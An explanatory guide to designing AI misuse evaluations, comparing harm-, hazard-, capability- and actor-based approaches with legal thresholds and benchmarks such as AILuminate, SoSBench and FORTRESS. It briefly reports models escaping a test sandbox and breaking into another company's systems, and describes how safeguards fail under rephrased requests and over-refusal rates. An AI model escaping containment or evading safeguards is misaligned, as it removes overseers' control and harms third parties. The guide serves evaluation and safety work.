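# How to structure evaluations of AI misuse: by harm, by listed hazard, by capability or by threat actor

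## What a misuse evaluation tests and what has to be chosen

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI system could help a person or group cause harm on purpose. AI developers run these evaluations on their models before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own. They usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who never consented. A general-purpose model can answer questions, write code and draft messages on almost any topic, so nobody can test every possible misuse. Evaluators have to divide misuses into categories and choose which to test. Even good tests will miss dangers that fit none of the categories.

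The definition of misuse excludes accidents and misalignment, where a model behaves in ways that its developers and users never intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, separates misuse from misalignment on the grounds that a model that obeys a malicious user is dangerous without being misaligned. The distinction is less clear in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models used skills that a criminal would want, but no criminal took part. The event would therefore fit into a set of tests sorted by skill, but not into one sorted by malicious user.

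### The path from a person to a harm

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives a detailed account of how misuse leads to harm. The AI Safety Institute at NIST, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote it as voluntary guidance, mainly for developers. It appears to have remained a draft as of October 2026, though CSIS and others still build on it. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, invited comments on this second version until March 15, 2025, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends when that consultation closed.

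NIST wants developers to draw up a list of threat profiles before they train a model. A threat profile describes one route to harm and has four parts:

1. the threat actor or actors who might misuse the model;
2. the chain of tasks that they must complete to bring about the harm;
3. the relevance of the model's capabilities to each of those tasks;
4. the harm or harms that the model could help them cause.

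The draft's glossary uses different wording for the parts and adds the mechanism by which the actor's success would lead to harm. The mechanism is worth recording too, because a stolen password, for example, harms nobody until someone uses it.

Harm to the public often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Others can require premises, materials or a means of distribution, and for some tasks the actor may already have a tool that works better than the model. CSIS compares this to a ladder: every actor has some rungs in place, AI adds a few, and others stay missing. For example, a model may explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't supply centrifuges. The explanation would help a lone amateur very little, but it might help a state that has the plant and lacks the specialists a good deal. Help with the bottleneck, the task that most limits an actor's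 chance of success, matters far more than help with something the actor could do anyway.

An evaluator can organize an evaluation around any of four points on this path. Harm is the end result to be prevented, such as deaths or economic damage. A capability is something the model can do, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. The threat actor is at the start of the path, with given skills, money, equipment and time. A hazard is a source of harm named in advance, such as a substance, a class of weapon or a prohibited kind of request. Hazard is not one of NIST's four parts, and naming one doesn't specify who the actor is or how much the model helps them.

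### One attack on a hospital, sorted four ways

Suppose a criminal group attacks a regional hospital with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group picks its target, collects public information about it, gets into the network, spreads from the first machine to the important ones, locks the records and demands money. Staff go back to paper, ambulances go to other hospitals, operations are delayed, and some patients are harmed. NIST lists ransomware among the goals of financially motivated attackers, and disruption of critical infrastructure among the outcomes serious enough to plan tests for.

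An evaluator who starts from the harm asks what could bring the hospital to a standstill. Besides ransomware, the causes could include an attack on the power supply or on a company that provides the hospital's software. The matching test is a complete attack on a replica network, scored by whether the clinical systems go down and for how long. The evaluator must also set a threshold for how many deaths or how much financial loss would make the result severe. Tests like this were scarce when NIST wrote. Evaluators had plenty of single puzzles but fewer simulations of whole networks and attack chains.

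On a list of hazards, the same attack falls under one entry, such as "ransomware" or "malicious code". The evaluator sends the model requests that fall under that entry, worded in many ways, and counts how often it complies. This test is easy to run and repeat, and it covers criminals who ask outright. But an attacker can also make requests that don't name the listed hazard. NIST points out that an attacker can pass off a deceptive email as ordinary outreach, or ask for separate pieces of code that do harm only in combination.

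A capability test includes neither the hospital nor the criminals. The evaluator gives the model code with known flaws and counts how many it finds, or places it in a practice network and records how far it gets. A high score means the model could help the hospital's own security staff as well as the gang. The skill tested also has to be narrow. NIST warns that success at finding one type of software flaw may be weak evidence about another type, and an attack on a hospital could depend on either.

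An evaluator who starts from the actor asks which criminals would benefit from the model. NIST suggests grouping attackers by motive and sophistication, because groups that rely on ready-made tools will use a model differently from those that develop their own. It also separates three ways a model could help: letting a group attempt more attacks with the same staff, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or enabling attacks by people who could not otherwise carry them out. To test the last of these, the evaluator recruits people with modest skills rather than experienced professionals, gives some of them the model, and compares how far those with and without it get in an authorised exercise.

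These tests can give conflicting results for the same model without any of them being wrong. The model may refuse every request that mentions ransomware, find software flaws faster than most specialists, and add little to what an established gang already does, yet still enable people who have never attacked anything to attack a hospital.

### Why the four do not fit on one list

Putting harms, hazards, capabilities and actors on one long list to avoid choosing between them has a problem, which a group at MIT ran into while sorting AI risks in general. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to build a common frame of reference from existing classifications, and by March 2025 they had extracted 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, gives 1,725 risks from 74. The group took a published classification, sorted the risks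 into it, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated the process until the risks fit.

No single classification worked, because some of the source documents classified risks by how, when or why they arise, while others named particular hazards and harms without addressing their causes. For example, "Diffusion of responsibility" and "Noisy Training Data" did not fit sensibly at the same level, or with the second under the first. The group therefore built two classifications. The causal one records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain one has seven areas, including misinformation and malicious use, with 24 subdomains. Each risk gets exactly one value for each causal question, but the domains overlap. Disinformation written by AI belongs under both misinformation and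 malicious use, so the coders had to pick whichever seemed more relevant.

Slattery and colleagues provide indirect evidence about misuse evaluations, because they sorted descriptions of risks, not tests. Their causal scheme does little to distinguish one misuse case from another, since misuse is by definition a deliberate human act and nearly always happens after deployment. But the problem they had with overlapping categories also applies to misuse evaluations, and it appears even within their domain list. The hospital attack fits the subdomain for cyberattacks and mass harm. Its extortion side fits the one for fraud and scams, which includes blackmail. The model's skill at breaking in fits "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which is in a different domain, with system failures. Counts of risks by category would therefore partly reflect the coders' habits. The MIT group has since kept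 its categories separate on a larger scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) that the group mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, which cover risks, actors, industry sectors and stages of a system's life.

### What a model can do and what it will refuse

However the evaluation is structured, the evaluator must also decide whether each test measures capability or safeguards. A capability test measures what the model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. A safeguard test measures whether an attacker can get past the model's refusals and the developer's filters and account checks.

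NIST treats capability tests and safeguard tests as separate practices. In a capability test, the evaluators improve the prompts, add software tools or train the model further. If real attackers could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators account for that when they interpret the result. A safeguard test needs a red team to play the attacker. The team gets a defined goal and at least as much information about the system as an attacker would have. If the team has less time or expertise than an attacker, NIST suggests making the task easier, for instance by splitting it into pieces.

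Confusing a model's capability with the strength of its safeguards produces errors in both directions. If evaluators score a refusal as a wrong answer, a capable model looks weak until someone finds a wording that gets an answer. NIST calls current safeguards brittle because models trained to decline harmful requests often comply when an adversary rephrases the request or adds text to it. Refusals also offer little protection once outsiders have the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and can retrain it. Conversely, a red team may fail only because the model lacks the ability being tested, in which case the failure provides no evidence about the safeguards. NIST suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and again inside the finished product.

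### Three kinds of test

Automated tasks are fixed sets of questions or exercises that a program can score. A biology set may contain hundreds or thousands of questions. In computer security, a common format is capture the flag, where the model must break into a prepared machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. NIST recommends starting with inexpensive tests like these and using them to rule out danger, because a model that fails at something easier than the real task will probably fail at the real task. Success is much weaker evidence of danger, because causing harm takes further steps that the test doesn't cover. By early 2025, the easier tasks had already become much less useful in some areas of biology and chemistry, since leading models often matched human experts on them.

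In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge whether its answers are accurate enough to use. They can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed question set doesn't allow. But their verdicts vary, and it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the tester's skill. NIST therefore considers hands-on expert tests of cyber tasks useful for exploring a risk but less suited to comparing models. People also use "red-teaming" for attacks on safeguards, so a report that a model "underwent red-teaming" could refer to either kind of test.

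The remaining kind is a trial that compares people with and without the model. It measures uplift, which is what the model adds beyond what the actor could already do with other tools. NIST applies the same idea to risk and calls it marginal risk. If 20 in 100 novices complete a task with ordinary web search and 30 in 100 complete it with both search and the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. Without the comparison group, the only result would be the 30% completion rate.

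In such trials, the participants' skills should match those of the threat actor, the groups must not share information, and there must be enough people to rule out an effect large enough to worry about. NIST also advises looking closely at the best performers, since a few people can gain a great deal even when the average gain is modest. For safety, evaluators often replace the dangerous task with a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills, or stop at a written plan. Where they stop can affect the result. CSIS cites one study in which a model helped non-experts write better laboratory protocols and another in which mid-2025 models brought no significant gain in finished laboratory work.

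### Which decision the test has to serve

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to assess the whole path from a skill to the harm it could lead to. NIST's procedure is to estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place and, if the developer cannot manage it adequately, to change, limit or delay the deployment. The procedure also includes a margin for what attackers will learn after deployment. A score for an isolated skill cannot support this decision because it leaves out who would benefit from the skill and what harm would follow.

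The people who build safeguards need finer distinctions between hazards, to know which requests to block, and between actors, to know whom to keep out. NIST's appendix on chemistry and biology sorts capabilities by how much legitimate use they have. Help with spreading a dangerous agent has almost no legitimate use, so a developer can restrict it severely. For laboratory assistance, which has many legitimate uses, NIST suggests checking a user's institution and monitoring use.

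When an evaluation is done for legal compliance, the law sets the categories, and they are seldom all of one kind. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked within days of the NIST draft's publication, defined a dual-use model partly by three examples: making CBRN weapons easier for non-experts to obtain or use, enabling powerful cyber operations through automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control. The first combines a threat actor with a hazard, the second is a capability, and the third is a behaviour that need not involve misuse. A compliance team working from such wording has to produce evidence for each phrase, even if it would have preferred a different structure.

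A government institute or a large customer may want to compare models. This requires identical tasks and similar computing budgets, which are easiest to arrange in capability tests. If a new model does worse than public ones at capture-the-flag puzzles, NIST treats that as some evidence that it is unlikely to be significantly better at finding flaws in real software. But the puzzles are smaller and simpler than real software, so even a sound ranking doesn't show whether any of the models could help someone break into a hospital's network.

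## Starting from the harm: deaths, injuries and economic damage

An evaluator who starts from the harm begins with the hospital's patients and comes to the software puzzles last. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the harm to prevent, including who would suffer it.
2. Set a severity threshold for it.
3. Work backwards from the harm to the events that could cause it, and from each event to the tasks that somebody would have to complete.
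4. Choose tests for those tasks.

Suppose the harm is patients dying across one region because its hospitals cannot treat them, and the threshold is 50 deaths. Ransomware in one hospital may not reach that threshold, because ambulances can take patients elsewhere. The evaluator therefore looks for events that would stop several hospitals at once or keep patients from reaching them. An attack on a software supplier that the hospitals share could do this, as could ransomware in the largest hospital on the same day as an attack on the ambulance dispatch system. An evaluator who starts from the deaths has a reason to test the ransomware and the dispatch attack together, whereas a list of hazards might contain them as separate entries that nobody would think to combine.

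The evaluator then works out what each event requires and breaks those requirements down into tasks that a model can attempt safely, such as getting into a copy of the supplier's network without setting off an alarm. It makes sense to start with tasks that appear under several events, since one result gives evidence about several routes to the harm.

Developers call this kind of search threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of advanced AI, traces it to cybersecurity and national security in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The central task is to map how a model could lead to a severe outcome, starting with broad kinds of catastrophe and narrowing to specific outcomes.

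### Meta's outcomes and scenarios

Meta's 2025 safety policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes, and Meta used threat modelling to write scenarios for each of them. The policy is meant to keep the risk of those outcomes within tolerable levels. Meta says it also assesses other risks and runs other evaluations.

In April 2026, Meta announced a replacement for its earlier policy in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta still names specific catastrophic outcomes first and then the threat scenarios that might enable them. The framework covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

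Those three areas limit what the search can find. Meta's staff can still discover a new way to close hospitals through a cyberattack. But none of the areas covers using a model to persuade thousands of patients to refuse treatment, which might kill more than 50 people. Meta says it prepares for other domains separately, so its other testing may cover such scenarios.

### How much harm counts as severe

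OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs which dangerous capabilities the company tracks, defines severe harm by two thresholds that are far apart: death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

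OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that this framework and the company's own policy may define catastrophic risk differently. An attack that killed 300 patients would pass the framework's threshold but fall well short of the one in the company's own policy.

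The lower figures match those in *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025). SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. An earlier draft, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, had the same dollar figure but required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

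Like California, New York halved the number of people in its harm threshold and left the damages figure unchanged. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the threshold of 50 people. The changes take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

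### Converting deaths into dollars

Each definition gives a number of people and an amount of money, but the two may not represent equal harm. One way to check is with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to weigh the costs of safety rules against their benefits. It reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower that risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current value for analyses with a 2025 base year.

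At that value, 50 deaths come to $710 million. The two thresholds in California's definition are therefore fairly close, with the $1 billion money threshold 1.4 times as high as the one for deaths. Under the earlier 100-person versions, the death threshold was the higher of the two, at $1.42 billion.

The Preparedness Framework gives its thresholds only as "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, so comparing them requires assuming specific numbers. If they mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, then at $14.2 million per death, the deaths are equivalent to $28.4 billion and the money to about 14,100 deaths. The money threshold is therefore seven times as high. Assuming 5,000 people and $500 billion gives the same ratio.

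| Definition | People | Their value if all die | Money | Money as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (lowest reading) | 2,000 dead or gravely injured | $28.4 billion | $200 billion | about 14,100 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | more than 50 dead | $710 million | $1 billion | about 70 |
| State of California, SB 53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | $710 million | more than $1 billion | about 70 |
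| New York State Senate, RAISE Act as amended | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | $710 million | more than $1 billion | about 70 |
| RAISE Act before amendment, as Route Fifty reported it | more than 100 dead or seriously injured | $1.42 billion | at least $1 billion | about 70 |

Because of the gap in the Preparedness Framework, an attack on payment systems that did $150 billion of damage and killed nobody would fall below the threshold, although that damage equals about 10,600 deaths at the official value of a life. An evaluator who followed the definition literally would have less reason to test for economic attacks than for lethal attacks that do equivalent harm.

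Injuries complicate the comparison, because both states count a serious injury the same as a death. US transport agencies value an injury as a fraction of a statistical life, depending on its severity. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) uses a six-level scale, with fractions of 0.593 at level five, 0.266 at level four and 0.105 at level three. The FAA's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis* calls level three "serious". Fifty injuries at that level come to about $75 million, less than a thirteenth of $1 billion. A court might read "serious injury" differently, but on any reading an incident that only injures people qualifies at a much lower dollar value than one that only destroys property. OpenAI mentions only fatalities in its legal framework, though it presents the figures as examples of severe harm and not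 as its outer limit.

The comparison also changes over time. In 2012 the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.1 million, so $1 billion would have equaled about 110 deaths. If the value keeps growing at the same pace, roughly 3.5% a year, it will reach $20 million around 2035, and $1 billion will then equal 50 deaths. California's law provides for annual recommendations on whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not on whether to update the harm figures.

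The conversion supports only rough comparisons. It applies to small risks spread over many people and was not designed for mass murder. Not all agencies still use such values, either. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on lives saved when it sets limits for two air pollutants, because it considered its past valuations too uncertain. The conversion is good enough to show that a definition is lopsided by a factor of seven, but a different official value could erase a factor of 1.4.

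It also exposes a problem with joining SB 53's two conditions with "or". Suppose an attack on several hospitals kills 40 people and does $900 million of damage. It meets neither condition, yet with the deaths valued at $568 million, the total harm is nearly $1.5 billion, about twice the value of 51 deaths with no damage. An attack that combines several methods is quite likely to do several kinds of harm, so evaluators should record deaths and losses together and state how they add them up.

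### The routes that SB 53 attaches to the harm

California's SB 53 sets a harm threshold but also limits which causes count. It counts the harm only if the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion, or evades the control of its developer or user. The first condition is a hazard, the second is a kind of autonomous conduct, and the third is a form of misalignment.

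Whether the hospital attack fits the definition depends on how closely the criminals supervise the model. It fits if they leave an AI agent to carry out the attack alone and more than 50 patients die. The plain wording appears to exclude an attack that they direct themselves, even if they use the model at every step and the same patients die. It also appears to exclude an attack with conventional explosives that a person plans with a model's help. Much of what evaluators mean by misuse involves a human who stays in charge, and the law's definition largely leaves this out unless CBRN weapons are involved.

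There are also three exclusions. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly available in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information works like an uplift test with an unusual baseline, because the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore point to a library or a search engine, but can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same answer. New York's amended Act has the same routes and exclusions.

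California and New York set a far lower threshold for reporting incidents. A developer must report a loss of control, or a theft of the model's weights, if it causes one death or bodily injury. The deadline is generally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A team that prepares only for the 50-person threshold could miss events that its employer has to report.

### Harms that are neither deaths nor money

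Evaluators commonly test for non-consensual sexual images, but these would almost never reach any of these thresholds. A leak of two million patients' records would also fall short unless it cost more than $500 per patient on average. An evaluator who starts from the harm therefore needs a wider list of harms than the law provides.

CSET's *Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm* separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which has no material effect or can't be observed directly. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, and lets users add their own categories. Anthropic distinguishes physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, as well as harms to people's autonomy. Either scheme would stop an evaluator from overlooking the leaked records, but neither includes a severity threshold for them.

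*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) gives much more detail. It lists 66 types of harm in eleven categories, six of them for harm to individuals and five for harm to things such as infrastructure, the economy and the environment. Loss of medical privacy, identity theft and blackmail over a person's reputation are separate entries, so a leak of hospital records would appear under at least three. The taxonomy also records how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible. Recording reversibility is useful in the hospital example because the hospital can restore its files from a backup but cannot make a published diagnosis secret again.

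Khan and Prithula report that their list of harm categories covers the harms in more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents, which is some evidence that it is complete. They also tested each category for redundancy by asking whether removing it would leave some harm that the others couldn't express. Neither check shows how a thousand cases of identity theft compare with one death, a comparison that an evaluator with a limited budget has to make.

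The UK's National Risk Register handles a similar difficulty by rating very different threats on common scales of impact. An AI evaluator could build a smaller version. On the privacy scale, for instance, level one might mean that a few hundred people's details leak briefly, and level five that millions of people's medical records become permanently public. The evaluator would then test every scenario that reaches level four on any scale. Whether level four for privacy is as bad as level four for deaths is a value judgement, and the evaluator should publish it so that others can disagree.

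Without such a scale, these harms tend to drop out of testing before release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, among its risks. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. It may be right about influence campaigns, which unfold in public over months. But this approach also means that the people deciding whether to release a model learn little about these harms from the evaluation.

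### Tests scored in money

An evaluator can score a test of economic harm in dollars. Companies often pay outside researchers a reward, called a bug bounty, for reporting a flaw in their software. BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, uses these rewards to put a price on the flaws that a model deals with. Anthropic has tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and scored them by how much money they could take in a simulated attack.

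Dollar scores are easier to compare with a $1 billion threshold than the percentage of puzzles solved, but the dollars mean different things in the two designs. A bounty is what a company will pay a researcher for a flaw, which can be a tiny fraction of the damage the flaw would allow. The hospitals' software supplier might offer $5,000 for a flaw that could close 20 hospitals. The balance of a smart contract is closer to the victims' loss, although a thief might not be able to sell everything at the quoted price.

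The total also depends heavily on the choice of targets. One contract that holds $100 million outweighs a thousand that hold $50,000 each, so a model could double its score through a single lucky success. Evaluators should therefore report how many targets the model broke as well as the amount. Neither method works for harm beyond what the attacker gains. A gang might collect a $2 million ransom from a hospital whose own losses are many times larger, not including the harm to patients.

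### From a test result to a number of deaths

Evaluators can't observe the harm itself, because evaluations are meant to prevent it. A test can show that a model shut down the clinical systems in a replica hospital network, but not how long a real hospital would take to recover, how many ambulances would reach another hospital in time, or how many patients would die on the way. Evaluators have to estimate those figures with a causal model based on past outages and input from people who run hospitals.

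Errors in such a model multiply. Suppose an evaluator estimates 50 deaths by multiplying four quantities, each of which could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The true figure could then be anywhere from about three, if all four are too high, to 800, if all four are too low. Even with an excellent test of the software, the evaluator could be wrong about whether the attack passes the threshold.

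A framework's harm threshold can have little connection to the capability levels it tests for. On the lowest reading, the money threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is 200 times the one in the company's legal framework. The two frameworks set almost the same capability levels, even though the lower threshold might be expected to require concern at lower levels of ability. In cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework's "High" level and the legal framework's Tier 2 both describe a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws. In biology and chemistry, both describe meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known threat. The top levels match as well.

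This is partly defensible, because a model that could contribute to thousands of deaths could also contribute to 50, so the same warning signs are relevant to both. But harms between the two thresholds are a problem. Ransomware, a well-known method of attack, might plausibly kill more than 50 people if used against several hospitals at once. Yet the legal framework places material help with attacks by known methods in Tier 1, the lowest of the three. OpenAI may have good reasons for thinking that such help would not lead to 50 deaths, but the tier descriptions don't include them. Reviewers of this kind of evaluation should ask how the developer got from the harm figure to the level of ability that supposedly corresponds to it.

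Despite these weaknesses, the scheme's main advantage is that it can accommodate a cause nobody has categorised. If criminals invent a new kind of attack on hospitals, the evaluator can add it to the events that could lead to deaths without changing the harm or the threshold. But people working backwards from the harm will find only the causes they can imagine, and California's definition covers only foreseeable risks.

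### Many small harms

A threshold for a single incident misses harm that is spread over many incidents. If criminals use one model to defraud 100,000 people of $20,000 each, the losses come to $2 billion, but each fraud falls far below a $1 billion threshold. Similarly, sixty unconnected gangs might each use the same model to attack a hospital, and one patient might die in each attack.

Whether a campaign counts as one incident or many could decide whether its harm meets the legal threshold, and neither California's law nor New York's defines "single incident". If one piece of malicious software takes down sixty hospitals, that looks like one incident, but if sixty gangs each take down one hospital, that looks like sixty, even though the model may have contributed just as much.

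OpenAI does not limit the definition in its Preparedness Framework to a single incident, and its stated concerns include a model greatly increasing the volume of cyberattacks. That leaves more room for accumulated harm. But OpenAI tracks a capability as a main category only if the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and slow losses from fraud might not qualify.

An evaluator can also set a threshold for the total harm that a model might contribute to in a year. To assess the risk of a single catastrophe, the evaluator tests whether the model can complete the hardest attack at all. For accumulated harm, it is more useful to measure how many ordinary attacks a small group can run with the model, what each one costs and how often it succeeds. A model that performs poorly on the hardest attack could still help criminals cause more than $1 billion in losses.

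### Whether an estimate of harm should decide a release

A developer who follows this scheme estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, then compares the estimate with a threshold. In their comments on NIST's first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), mainly from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued against deciding releases this way because risk estimates are still too unreliable. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Developers can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold more reliably than they can estimate risk. The risk estimate would remain one input to the decision.

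This still depends on the unreliable estimate. Somebody has to use the same causal model to judge how much harm a level of ability would cause before deciding that it calls for safeguards. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place too. The mistake may also be harder to notice, because the people deciding on the release will see a test score but no estimate of deaths. Schuett and colleagues themselves call risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds and want developers to use both. NIST kept risk estimates in its second draft.

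Their proposal does move the uncertain judgement earlier. A developer can set a capability threshold long before a model is ready, when no launch date depends on the answer and outside experts have time to object. An estimate made in the last week before a release is easier to distort. SB 53 similarly starts from the 50 deaths or $1 billion, then requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. It does not expressly require them to publish the estimate that links those thresholds to that harm.

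## Starting from a list of hazards: substances, weapons and prohibited topics

An evaluator who starts from a list of hazards, such as nerve agents or stolen passwords, only has to count how often the model helps with them. This avoids uncertain estimates of who is asking, whether the answer would work and how many people it would kill.

The entries in a hazard list usually come from laws and treaties, control lists or usage policies. Laws and treaties define crimes and banned weapons. Control lists, which governments keep to restrict who may trade or hold dangerous materials, name individual substances and microbes. Usage policies state what a developer forbids its customers to do. Control lists are the most exact, but they cover only what officials have agreed on, often years ago. Usage policies are broader, but the developer can rewrite them at any time, so evaluation scores from a year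 apart may be based on different rules.

### AILuminate's twelve categories

AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry nonprofit that grew out of tests of computing speed. A working group open to anyone chose its hazards by consensus. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which tests general-purpose chatbots in English. MLCommons has since added French, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* still gives twelve categories for version 1.1:

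| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical hazards | nonviolent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual hazards | sexual content; specialized advice (on elections, finance, health or law) |

Each category defines what the model may and may not write. Under "indiscriminate weapons", for example, an answer may contain information about such weapons but may not enable, encourage or endorse making them. Graders accept general knowledge of the kind a search engine would return, but they mark an answer as a violation if it offers obscure information or assembles public information into a plan of action.

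Three contractors supplied the prompts in roughly equal numbers. Developers can practise on one set of 12,000, and MLCommons keeps another 12,000 secret for the official test. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright, and others imitate one who knows a little about safety measures and adds a false excuse, such as being a safety researcher. Several language models jointly grade each answer as violating or not. MLCommons trained some of these graders on human-labelled answers, with each label decided by a majority of three raters.

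A chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the rules. MLCommons grades the chatbot by dividing this score by a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring models with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of 0.5 or less gets "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 gets "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 gets "Fair", and anything higher gets "Poor". For example, if the reference score is 2%, a chatbot that scores 2.5% has a ratio of 1.25 and gets "Good".

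Only the "Excellent" grade has a fixed threshold of 0.1%, or 12 answers out of 12,000. No system had reached it on version 1.0, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. The other grades depend on the reference, so a chatbot's grade can fall when small open models improve, even if its own answers stay the same. The percentages are therefore better for comparing results across years.

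The hospital attack shows how coarse the categories are. AILuminate has no entry for ransomware, or even for cyberattacks in general. Hacking is one example under "nonviolent crimes", along with fraud, theft, drug production and the illegal manufacture of firearms. The category's definition lists six groups of crimes, so if the contractors divided their work evenly, about 167 of its 1,000 prompts concern cybercrime. A chatbot could comply with half of those and still violate the rules on only about 8% of the category's prompts. The "nonviolent" label is also misleading, since an attack on a hospital can kill patients.

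### Prompts from regulations and from security hazards

A benchmark with narrower entries can cover hazards in more depth. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes its entries from documents such as fire-safety standards and United Nations drug controls. It has 3,000 prompts, 500 for each of six fields: biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology.

The team first extracted terms that a regulation classifies as hazardous. In chemistry, they kept only substances with the highest rating on two scales. They looked up other names for each term, including trade names and formulas, because a model may refuse a request that uses the everyday name but answer one that uses the formula. They inserted the terms into templates for harmful requests and had a language model rewrite the results for variety. Finally, they tried the prompts on three small, weakly protected models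 and dropped those that drew no harmful answer from any of them.

On the finished test, DeepSeek-R1 gave rule-breaking answers to 84.9% of prompts, GPT-4.1 to 50.3% and GPT-5 to 20.4%. These models all date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The differences between fields are more informative. GPT-5's rate was 10.4% in physics but 41.8% in pharmacology, which earlier benchmarks had covered less. Jiang and colleagues also note that GPT-4.1 can score as low as zero on AdvBench, an older and more general set of harmful requests. Developers had apparently protected their models best against the kinds of requests that earlier benchmarks tested.

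The filtering step tends to remove the prompts where a new model could add most to what an attacker already has. Jiang and colleagues reason that if no weak model gives a harmful answer to a prompt, stronger ones will probably refuse or won't know the answer either, but a stronger model may know things that the weak ones don't.

*FORTRESS* by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), from the data company Scale AI, starts from security hazards instead. It has 500 expert-written prompts on CBRN weapons and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, so that graders can credit partial help. Each is also paired with a harmless prompt on a similar subject to catch models that refuse too much, since otherwise a model that refused everything would score best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a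 risk score of only 14 out of 100 but refused 22% of the harmless prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 66 and refused 1.4% of them.

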